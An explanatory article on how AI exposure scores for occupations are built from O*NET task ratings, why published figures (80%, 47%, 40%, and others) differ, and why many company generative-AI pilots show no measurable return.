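# AI exposure estimates for work tasks, and why many company AI pilots do not reach production

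## What do exposure estimates and pilot failure rates measure?

An exposure estimate measures how much of people's work could be done substantially faster with artificial intelligence (AI). A pilot failure rate measures the share of company AI trials that end before regular use or end with no gain visible in the company's accounts. Both are often cited in arguments about AI and jobs, and the best-known exposure estimate seems to contradict the best-known failure rate.

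*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that around 80% of US workers are in occupations where large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI.

A high exposure estimate and a high pilot failure rate can both be true. The 80% figure is the share of workers who have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to AI. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. If all tasks take equally long, someone with a 40-hour week who only just meets the 10% threshold has four hours of exposed tasks. AI could save that person two hours a week, perhaps a little more, provided that it works as rated and the person uses it.

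The 95% figure, by contrast, is a share of organizations and is based on financial results. Saving an employee two hours a week does not raise profit unless the firm sells more as a result or pays for fewer hours. Challapally and colleagues found roughly this pattern with general chatbots. Many firms had them, and they helped individuals get through their work but did not change profit. A procurement executive at a drug company told them it was hard to justify a tool that made the team faster but affected neither revenue nor measurable costs.

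### A job as a bundle of tasks

Exposure estimates depend on describing work as a series of tasks and asking which of them a computer could perform. This idea is older than language models. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) applied it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They argued that the computers of the time could perform routine tasks, which a machine can complete by following explicit programmed rules. Nonroutine tasks, such as driving through city traffic or reading the scrawl on a personal check, had rules that nobody could write down well enough to program.

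On this view a technology acts on tasks, and a job changes because some of the tasks in it do. A cash machine cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation, as Autor and colleagues noted, and it still took over much of what bank tellers did. They wrote the argument down as a small model of production:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, R is routine labor, N is nonroutine labor and C is computer capital. Because C is added to R inside the bracket, computer capital is a perfect substitute for routine labor, and the wage for routine work has to fall as computers get cheaper. N is outside the bracket, and one more unit of it adds β × [(R + C)/N]¹⁻ᵝ to output, an amount that rises as C grows. Cheaper computers therefore lower the value of the routine part of a bookkeeper's work and raise the value of the nonroutine part.

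US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model fairly well. Labor moved from routine to nonroutine tasks, and it moved most in the industries that computerized fastest. Autor and colleagues estimated that these shifts could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Task changes within occupations that kept the same name made up almost half of that effect. Counting only the number of workers in an occupation, such as bookkeeping, misses these changes.

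### The terms, with a bookkeeping clerk as the example

Most exposure estimates use tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The release that Eloundou and colleagues used has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task is a short phrase attached to one occupation.

O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* is a typical entry. These clerks compute, classify and record figures to keep financial records complete. Each task has an importance score out of 100, and many are labeled "core". Voorhees Center's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a summary of the 2022 release, lists scores of 95 for operating accounting software, which clerks do at least hourly, 94 for checking entries and arithmetic, which they do daily, and 89 for receiving and banking cash and checks. The job also includes matching order forms with invoices, sorting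 out discrepancies and answering questions about accounts.

Matching orders with invoices is an exposed task if AI could cut the clerk's time by half or more at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Direct exposure covers what a general chatbot can do on its own, which might include drafting a reminder to a late payer. Matching invoices in bulk would more plausibly count as integration-dependent exposure, since someone first has to build software around the model or connect it to the company's records. Carrying cash to the bank is presumably not exposed.

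Exposure doesn't specify whether AI does a task itself, such as matching invoices (automation), or helps a clerk do it (augmentation). Eloundou and colleagues deliberately count both as exposure. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT report, describes recent examples of augmentation in which organizations use generative AI to speed up near-routine tasks that take time from more valuable work, and to help novices perform like more experienced workers.

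An exposure score is also a judgment based on reading a task description, not on timing workers. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the US economic research group Equitable Growth, says the scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture." "Conjecture" is a bit harsh for careful ratings by people who know the technology, but the column is right that the scores are not measurements.

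Adoption means actual use, and workers and firms can adopt separately. Fortune (2025), covering the report by Challapally and colleagues, wrote that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had an official subscription. (A chart in the original report labels the 90% as a share of employees, which would be a different and much stronger finding.)

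A pilot is a limited trial. For example, an accounts department might run a matching tool on one supplier's invoices for three months while a clerk checks the results. In production, the same tool handles live invoices every day, and someone is responsible for errors such as paying the wrong supplier. A measurable return is a gain in revenue or profit that the firm can attribute to the project.

A tool can reach production without ever showing a measurable return, so the share of tools that fail to reach production can differ from the share that fail to show a return. Challapally and colleagues partly merged the two. They counted a specialized tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives credited it with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that ran every day but helped only a little would not have counted as successful.

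### 47% or 9%

A similar figure caused a good deal of alarm ten years before the language-model estimates. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) placed 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) built on the same expert judgments and put the US share at 9%.

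Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled each occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings of what each occupation demands. The ratings, which included finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, were proxies for the abilities they considered hardest to automate. The model estimated the probability of a 1 for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne counted everyone working in an occupation above 0.7 as high-risk, including bookkeeping clerks, whose occupation scored 0.98.

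When Frey and Osborne hid half of the labels, their model predicted them well, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels were consistent, but they could still be wrong. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, objected that accountants and auditors had been labeled automatable, although their listed tasks include interviewing staff and interpreting how an organization is performing.

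Arntz and colleagues objected instead that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. They assigned Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents, estimated how those probabilities varied with the tasks and other characteristics that people reported, and used the result to score each person separately. Only 9% of US workers scored 70% or higher. To explain why, they cited a second survey, in which just 24% of bookkeeping clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 92%, the share was 4%.

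The two examples support slightly different points. The clerks do seem to differ from one another. Nearly every salesperson deals with other people, so the salespeople hardly differ at all, and the dispute is over whether 92% was ever a sensible score for the occupation.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected, fairly, that the rival model used sex, education and income as inputs, so an accountant's job looked safer the more it paid. They also doubted that tasks vary much within an occupation, and expected firms to standardize the work anyway once a machine was worth having. A later OECD study left out the demographic inputs and found that 14% of jobs scored above 70% for automatability, with a further 32% between 50% and 70%. Lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would therefore raise the OECD's figure from 14% to 46%. Much of the difference between the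 well-known estimates depends on how many jobs score just below the chosen cut-off. Both later studies also took their information about automatability from the same 70 hand-made labels, so neither is independent evidence about what machines can do.

None of these figures was a forecast of job losses. Osborne and Frey said in 2018 that theirs "wasn't even a prediction", and in the 2013 paper they disclaimed any attempt to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. But they also described high-probability occupations as likely to be replaced "relatively soon", so some readers understandably took the figure for a prediction. Coelli and Borland checked the scores against US employment from 2013 to 2018 and found that they added nothing to the older division between routine and nonroutine work. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with the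 2023 language-model scores, which policy analysts keep reusing without the warnings that Eloundou and colleagues attached.

### From an exposed task to a changed job

Arntz and colleagues did not treat even their 9% estimate as a forecast of job losses, because firms are slow to adopt new technology, people may be cheaper than machines, and workers can switch to other tasks. Considerations like these give four steps between an exposed task and a changed job.

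1. AI can do the task reliably. A rating that AI could halve the time for matching invoices is no evidence that it will match them correctly, month after month, on one firm's untidy paperwork.
2. Doing so pays. The clerk's saved time has to be worth more than the software, the work of connecting it to the accounts, and the checking cost, meaning the time and money people spend verifying and correcting what the AI produces. The target can also move: Arntz and colleagues pointed out that wages may fall when machines compete with workers, which makes the workers worth keeping.
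3. A firm puts the system into production. Law, liability and a shortage of people who can run it may all get in the way. In a 2015 survey that Arntz and colleagues cite, only 4% of German firms had started, or were about to start, projects under the government's well-publicized plan for digital industry.
4. The firm alters the job or its staffing. It might hire fewer clerks. It might also have the same clerks spend their afternoons chasing late payers, or win enough new business to need more of them.

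Work can stop at any of these steps. As a made-up example, if half the tasks that reached each step got through it, one exposed task in sixteen would end in a changed job. Exposure estimates describe tasks before the first step. Pilot failure rates describe projects that stopped before production or before a visible return, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the tool made mistakes, cost too much or had no manager willing to take responsibility for it.

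The order can also vary. A clerk who pastes supplier emails into a personal chatbot has changed how the job gets done without the firm putting anything into production. A firm can also earn a return without changing its own jobs. In the interviews by Challapally and colleagues, most implementations did not cut headcount, and the best performers reported saving money on outsourcing and outside agencies.

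## How is an estimate of the share of exposed work built?

The most widely reused exposure estimate comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who released it as a working paper in 2023 and published a version in *Science* in 2024. Three of the four researchers listed OpenAI as an affiliation. According to the AI company Cohere (2026), such scores are in demand because figures on jobs and pay may not clearly reflect a new technology until years after it arrives. Until then, researchers base their estimates on what AI can plausibly do.

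A rater first reads a short description of some work and labels it. The rest is arithmetic, but it involves several choices that change the headline figure substantially.

### The test and the labels

The O*NET release that Eloundou and colleagues used lists tasks and also 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general descriptions of work that several occupations can share. One activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier cashing patrons' checks and an online merchant emailing sales confirmations.

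For each task or activity, the rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software and the most powerful OpenAI language model. The question is whether the model could cut the time needed by at least half at equal quality. The instructions describe the AI of early 2023. The model takes text in and gives text out, can handle about 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing from the past year unless someone supplies it. The rater then picks one of four labels:

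- **E0, no exposure.** The model cannot halve the time, or it makes the result worse. Work that needs a lot of human contact, such as in-person demonstrations, also belongs here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone can halve the time, through ChatGPT or a similar interface. Examples are translating text, editing code and summarizing a medium-length document.
- **E2, exposure by LLM-powered applications** (LLM is short for large language model). The model alone is not enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would be. This is integration-dependent exposure. Such software might search a company's own documents, look up current facts online or summarize something longer than 2,000 words.
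- **E3, exposure given image capabilities.** The work would go much faster if the system could also handle images, for example to read text from a PDF. This label was there to make rating easier, and Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their analyses.

They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the ratings. In their own trial labeling, the threshold closely matched whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

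The instructions also include labeled examples, which show how much the ratings depend on judgment. Prescribing allergy medication gets E2, because a model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions, although a person still has to make the final decision. Negotiating contracts also gets E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its position and let the model resolve the dispute, with the caveat that many people would have to agree to work this way. Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology gets E1, because a model can supposedly learn the theory in training. That rating seems to overestimate what AI could do in 2023.

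The line between E1 and E2 has also moved since then. Ordinary chatbots now read long documents, open PDFs and search the web, all of which counted as added software in 2023. More generally, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) that these ratings assume AI no more capable than what existed in mid-2023. They are best read as a record of what informed people expected at that time.

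### From labels to a score

Eloundou and colleagues turned the labels into three scores for each occupation:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label, and E2 includes E3. Alpha counts only what the model can do on its own, and zeta also counts everything that added software might make possible. Beta gives half credit for work that needs added software, to allow for the investment involved. The half is a convention and isn't based on an estimate of what the software would cost.

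Suppose, to take an invented case, that a clerk's job has five tasks of equal weight. Drafting payment reminders gets E1. Matching invoices with the company's orders gets E2, and so does answering suppliers' questions from the company's records. Carrying cash to the bank and showing a new colleague around the office both get E0. The scores are:

alpha = 1/5 = 0.2

beta = (1 + 0.5 × 2)/5 = 0.4

zeta = (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6

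If the threshold is half of all tasks, the job counts as "half exposed" only under zeta.

Weighting every task equally is a choice, and different weights change the scores even when the work and the AI stay the same. O*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight for many of their results. If the clerk's three exposed tasks are core and the other two are supplemental, the scores rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the job reaches one half under beta too. If only the two unexposed tasks are core, the scores fall to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, and the job isn't half exposed under any of the three measures.

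These differences seem to cancel out across the whole economy. Eloundou and colleagues also ran an analysis using O*NET's importance ratings and found no significant change. Individual occupations can still get odd results without those ratings. The researchers mention that barbers ranked as fairly exposed. Presumably a barber's record-keeping and ordering count for too much relative to cutting hair.

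None of these weights measures time. A task that takes the clerk ten minutes a month can count as much as one that fills every morning, so an alpha of 0.2 does not mean that AI could speed up the work that takes up a fifth of the clerk's hours.

### Two sets of raters

The labels came from people and, separately, from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The people mostly rated activities rather than tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the activities that clearly called for physical work or dexterity. Contractors who had reviewed language models' output for OpenAI labeled the rest, along with some individual tasks. The contractors knew the technology well, but for most activities they did not know which occupations were involved, so they could not easily have told the casino cashier's work from the online merchant's. Where the labels differed widely, Eloundou and colleagues collected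 more labels for specific tasks.

An early version of GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted its instructions until its ratings agreed better with a sample of human labels. This adjustment produced part of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

On whether a task has any exposure, with or without added software, GPT-4 and the people agreed 82.1% of the time. On whether the model alone is enough, they agreed 80.8% of the time. The second figure looks nearly as good as the first but is much worse. People gave E1 to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 gave it to about 14%. Two raters who handed out E1 at random at those rates would still agree on about 75% of tasks, mostly because neither gave it:

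0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75

The two rates for any exposure are 47% and 56%, and raters labeling at random at those rates would agree only about half the time. The two sets of ratings also correlate more strongly for any exposure (0.65) than for direct exposure (0.22).

People and GPT-4 broadly agreed on which tasks AI could help with, but they hardly agreed on which of those tasks needed extra software. This disagreement makes alpha the least reliable of the three scores, even though it seems the most cautious. It also affects beta, to a lesser extent.

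Raters sometimes disagreed for reasons other than AI's abilities. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that raters tended to disagree about meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, and about work such as counseling, where rules or norms call for human judgment. Two raters could agree on what a model can do in a counseling session and still disagree about whether anyone would want it there.

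Averaging over an occupation's tasks hides much of the disagreement between human and GPT-4 ratings, so the two sets of beta scores for whole occupations look fairly similar. The ratings differ more at the extremes. Under zeta, people rated every task as exposed in 15 occupations, while GPT-4 did so in 86, including accountants and auditors.

### From occupations to headlines

Eloundou and colleagues estimated the number of workers in each occupation from 2020 and 2021 employment counts, which mainly cover employees in the formal economy and leave out most self-employed people. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, although Arntz and colleagues showed in 2016 how much people with the same job title can differ. The last step is to add up the workers in occupations that reach a chosen threshold. If 1,000 people had the invented clerk's job, with its beta of 0.4, all 1,000 would count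 as having at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and none as having at least 50%.

The best-known figures rest on different scores:

| Figure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Workers in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed | Beta |
| 19% | Workers in occupations with at least 50% of tasks exposed | Beta |
| About 15% | Tasks exposed to a language model alone | Alpha |
| 47% to 56% | Tasks exposed once software is added | Zeta (47% from people, 56% from GPT-4) |
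| 1.8% | Jobs with over half their tasks affected, using simple interfaces | Alpha |
| Just over 46% | Jobs with over half their tasks affected, with current and likely future software | Zeta |

The last two figures are from the *Science* version, where Eloundou and colleagues' descriptions of the two cases correspond to alpha and zeta.

The 80% figure uses beta, which gives tasks that need added software half the weight of directly exposed tasks, so its "at least 10% of tasks" is not a literal count. An occupation reaches a beta of 0.1 if 10% of its tasks are directly exposed, if 20% need added software, or if it has some equivalent mixture of the two. In a 40-hour week of equally long tasks, that could mean four hours of directly exposed work or eight hours of work that needs added software.

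The choice of score matters much more at the 50% threshold. In the 2023 paper, the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed is about 3% under alpha, 19% under beta and 49% under zeta. The scores differ only in how much credit a task gets for software that someone might build. People rated 47% of tasks as exposed, but 32 percentage points of that depended on such software. Quoting 47% as the share of work that ChatGPT could speed up in 2023 therefore roughly triples the actual estimate of 15%.

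The pattern across occupations is probably more reliable than any single percentage, since it appears under all three scores and with both sets of raters. Exposure tends to rise with pay and preparation. In the human ratings, the average beta is 0.06 for occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, and 0.47 for those that need two to four years, such as database administration. It falls to 0.43 for those that need the most preparation, such as law. Occupations that rely on writing and programming score higher than those that rely on science and critical thinking. In 34 occupations, including stonemasons, short-order cooks and athletes, neither people nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks.

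When Eloundou and colleagues compared their ratings with several earlier measures at once, a higher score on Frey and Osborne's 2013 measure went with slightly lower exposure to language models. The two sets of scores are about different machines, so a reader who treats both as "the risk from AI" will get contradictory advice about which jobs to worry about.

### Earlier routes to an exposure score

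Researchers had built AI exposure scores before ChatGPT existed, usually from O*NET's descriptions of work. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work for the O*NET program, 16 of which used O*NET data. The methods differ mainly in how they connect those descriptions to AI.

In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) estimated how suitable work activities were for machine learning, meaning programs that improve at a task through experience. Crowd workers judged 2,069 O*NET activities against 23 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They considered, for example, whether someone could measure an activity's actions and results well enough for a machine to learn how the actions lead to the results. The researchers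 averaged the answers to score each activity, then used those scores to rate tasks and, in turn, occupations.

Occupations had similar scores, with the middle half between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9. Task scores varied far more, and few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that firms would gain more from redesigning jobs, by separating the suitable tasks from the rest, than from trying to automate whole occupations. Their scores covered only technical feasibility and did not account for cost, law or how organizations work.

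A different approach starts with the abilities a job requires. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, matched progress in AI to the human abilities that O*NET lists, and added these up for each occupation. They estimated which occupational descriptions AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015, then checked their estimates against the official 2016 update of those descriptions. Exposure scores are rarely checked against anything but other scores. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, validated their ratings mainly by comparing them with earlier exposure measures.

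In *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Felten, Raj and Seamans linked ten uses of AI, such as speech recognition and language modeling, to 52 abilities. According to Putka and colleagues, crowd workers answered yes or no for each pairing, and the abilities were then weighted by their importance and prevalence in each occupation. The resulting score shows whether one occupation is more exposed than another, but not what share of its tasks is exposed or whether AI replaces or complements the worker.

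Michael Webb, a researcher at Stanford, used patents instead of human ratings of AI. According to *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, an article from the US think tank Brookings, he compiled 8,000 verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease" and "recognize image", from 16,400 patents. He then looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions and scored a task higher the more often its pairs appeared in AI patents. This method avoids asking anyone to guess what AI can do. But a patent shows only that an inventor wanted to protect an idea, and the invention may never have worked well or sold.

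The approaches can disagree sharply about a particular job. Animal scientists have the second-lowest listed score for machine learning suitability, yet the human raters of 2023 put them among the five most exposed occupations, with a beta of 78%. Changes in AI between the two estimates may be part of the reason. A system that learns to predict a measured result is of limited use to someone who studies livestock, but one that drafts and summarizes text could help with much of the paperwork. Across all occupations, those more suitable for machine learning do tend to be more exposed to language models. The ability-based score adds almost nothing to predicting that exposure once the other measures are included.

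### What the ratings cannot show

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact that does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. They do not predict how fast anyone will adopt the technology, and they warn that AI may perform worse in practice than in theory, particularly on complex or open-ended tasks.

Others have read the ratings as estimates of automation anyway. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses them to sort US employment by "automation potential". It reports that AI has no potential to substitute for workers in 29% of jobs and could automate less than half of the activities in another 29%. But the original ratings don't show whether AI can substitute for workers. For example, the instructions to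 raters count prescribing allergy medication as exposed, even though they leave the final decision to a person.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the ratings more carefully. It ranks occupations on each of the six sets of scores (alpha, beta and zeta, each from people and from GPT-4) and takes the median rank. It then combines this rank with other sources, including measures based on recorded AI use, and sorts occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high". The Bureau says that a category is not a forecast of employment or wages, and that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation. Using the median rank also avoids having to choose between alpha, beta and zeta. However, the "very high" category shows only that an occupation ranks above others, not how much of its work AI could speed up.

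Exposure estimates also rest on a more basic assumption, that jobs can be divided into tasks. Eloundou and colleagues point out that competent work may depend on tacit skills that no task list includes, and that some tasks cannot start until others are finished. If a list of tasks does not validly describe how people work, they write, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated."

Putka and colleagues also make this point, drawing on industrial psychology, which has studied job performance for about a century. Researchers in that field distinguish carrying out tasks from contextual performance, the other behavior an organization needs to function, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance far less. If they are right, scores built only from tasks overstate how much of a job AI can do. They do not test this expectation,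 but it fits the example of the invented clerk, whose five tasks don't include noticing that a supplier sounds worried about getting paid.

The estimates also depend on what the raters know. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations and may have misjudged unfamiliar work. Adding raters would not necessarily help. As Putka and colleagues argue, people who know a job well often know little about AI, and vice versa, and averaging cancels out individual errors but not those caused by a gap in knowledge that all the raters share. They propose that O*NET use several language models as raters, with separate indices for automation and augmentation.

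However, a model's ratings can change with the wording of its instructions. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 two slightly different versions, it assigned the same label to only 76% of tasks. The average exposure of an occupation, measured by beta, was 0.33 with one wording and 0.26 with the other.

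## Why do published exposure figures differ so much?

Widely quoted estimates of how much work is exposed to AI range from about a tenth to about two-thirds. Much of that gap exists because the estimates count different things, not because of disagreement about what AI can do.

Published exposure figures measure shares of different things. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) figure, from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), is a share of workers. So is the figure from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labor agency, which updated its index in 2025. Párraga Pérez (2025) summarizes the ILO's results in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs published shares of jobs and of work in 2023. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, published a share of working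 hours in November 2025. The Iceberg Index, which an MIT-led team released the same year, gives a share of wages.

| Source | Figure | Unit and region | What counts as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | Almost 40% (about 60% in advanced economies) | Workers, worldwide | Their occupation scores above the median on an exposure index |
| ILO, 2025 | About 25% (3.3% in the top category) | Workers, worldwide | Their occupation falls into one of four exposure levels, based on how automatable its tasks are |
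| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About two-thirds | Jobs, US | AI could automate at least some of the job |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About a quarter | Work, US | AI could do the work |
| McKinsey, 2025 | About 57% | Working hours, US | Existing AI agents and robots could in theory do the activity |
| Iceberg Index, 2025 | 11.7% | Wages, US | AI has the technical ability to perform the skills that the wages pay for |

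The two Goldman Sachs figures express the same estimate in different units, but the larger one sounds far more alarming. If two-thirds of jobs are exposed and AI could do a quarter of all work, AI could do a little over a third of the work in an average exposed job. McKinsey's 57% also includes physical work that robots could do, which estimates for language models leave out.

The IMF's definition, the oddest of the five, counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median on the ability-based index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. About half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed, and the 40% figure is the share of the world's workers in those occupations. If AI became twice as capable and every occupation's score doubled, the figure would still be 40%. The headline number reads like an absolute measure, although in the IMF paper Cazzaniga and colleagues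 state that their measures "offer only a relative interpretation".

The IMF also splits the exposed occupations by complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support the worker rather than replace them. Judges are highly exposed because AI can analyze text, but few societies would let AI rule on cases unsupervised. Clerical workers have less such protection. In the average advanced economy, 27% of workers are in exposed occupations with high complementarity and 33% are in those with low complementarity. So the IMF expects AI mostly to help nearly half of the 60% of workers who are exposed, provided they have the skills to use it.

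The 2024 figure was still in use in January 2026, when the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune put it in a headline, *40% of jobs globally are exposed to AI* (2026). The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) also still sorted occupations by exposure and complementarity.

The IMF and ILO both find that richer countries are more exposed, but their figures differ. The IMF estimates exposure at 26% in low-income countries and 60% in advanced economies. The ILO estimates 11% and 34%, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. Developing economies are less exposed to automation overall but have comparable potential for augmentation, according to a 2026 ILO working paper. The gap between rich and poor countries therefore depends partly on whether an index counts automation or augmentation.

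Estimates would still differ if they all used the same unit. Researchers who use the same country, task list and definition of exposure get very different results.

### Changing the rater

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much exposure ratings depend on the AI model that produces them. They had OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, all newer than GPT-4, rate the same O*NET tasks using the rubric from Eloundou and colleagues.

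The models' mean exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold spread. Pairs of models gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks. Two models' scores for a task can differ by at most 1, so if all tasks count equally, the models with the highest and lowest averages, which are 0.37 apart, must label at least 37% of tasks differently. Much of their disagreement may therefore come from one model generally giving higher scores than the other.

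The spread is wider still with a cut-off. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the research, Yin says that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51% there. Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives the example of economists, whom GPT-4 had rated 10% exposed. GPT-5 rated them just over 50% exposed, and Claude 80%. (In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, Yin describes the range from 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. Other accounts describe it as average exposure, which fits the 3.6-fold spread in the mean.)

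GPT-5's ratings were about twice as high as GPT-4's, probably in part because AI had improved and GPT-5's training data reflected this. But that can't explain the differences between the newer models, which all came out in 2025 and rated the same tasks.

A better explanation is that the models interpreted the question differently. According to the Financial Times, Claude rated AI's ability to manage and supervise people particularly highly, and scored both chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed. Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Lund and colleagues note that the disagreements were largest for supervisory roles and for occupations that combine mental and physical work. It's unclear what halving the time would mean for supervising a factory floor. An AI system could draft the shift schedule in seconds, but someone might still have to be there for the whole shift.

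The choice of rater also affects research on employment. Economists often compare how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations or places, a method called difference-in-differences. Yin and colleagues did this with each model's exposure scores. The size of the estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold across models, and the estimate for counties ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

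The change of sign matters less than it seems to, because the positive estimate is statistically insignificant and so compatible with no effect. Yin's summary in the opinion piece, that exposure under another model "predicted employment gains", is therefore too strong. But the disagreement is still a problem, because a researcher who had used only one of the models could have reported evidence of job losses that disappears with a different rater.

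Yin and colleagues recommend that studies report results from several models. They also call the whole approach circular, because it uses AI to measure AI's own reach. Records of actual AI use are an alternative, and GPT-4's ratings match them better than the newer models' ratings do. But these records have their own biases. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that switching the platform behind the records changed the estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9.

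### Credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used seven raters at once. They chose seven fairly small AI models whose weights anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work, and had each one rate 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task. The procedure had four steps:

1. A search program looked for up to five relevant passages for each task, from about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts.
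2. Each model read these passages together with six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion.
3. The model split the task into two to five smaller parts and chose a label from E0 to E3, based on the part that dominates the time. A quick drafting step could not make a long physical task count as exposed.
4. The researchers combined the seven scores, either as a plain average or with weights that they fitted to Anthropic's records of how people use Claude.

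They also updated the rubric's imagined AI system to a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts. It has no custom connection to company systems, so work that needs one still counts as integration-dependent.

Fitting the weights to usage lowered the scores because recorded usage was so low. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use under Anthropic's measure, so the target average was 0.067. The lowest-scoring of the seven models averaged 0.205. No mixture of the seven could average less than that, and the fitting procedure gave about half the weight to the lowest scorer. The plain average therefore seems the better guide to what AI can do, and Mouchel and colleagues recommend it for that purpose.

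They then varied the credit for tasks that need further software or image capabilities. An occupation's score is:

score = E1 + δ × (E2 + E3)

E1, E2 and E3 are again shares of the occupation's tasks, and δ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting δ to 0, 0.5 or 1 gives the alpha, beta and zeta scores of the 2023 paper. The invented clerk from the last section had one-fifth of tasks labeled E1 and two-fifths labeled E2, for a score of 0.2 + 0.4δ. The score passes 0.5 when δ passes 0.75, and all workers in that job are then counted as exposed at once.

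This is how many million US workers, out of roughly 131 million, are in occupations that score above 0.5:

| Weight δ | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | Seven models, plain average | Seven models, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Under the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold even when the labels stay the same. The newer ratings are less sensitive because they rely less on hypothetical software. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the seven models put 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven also labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did.

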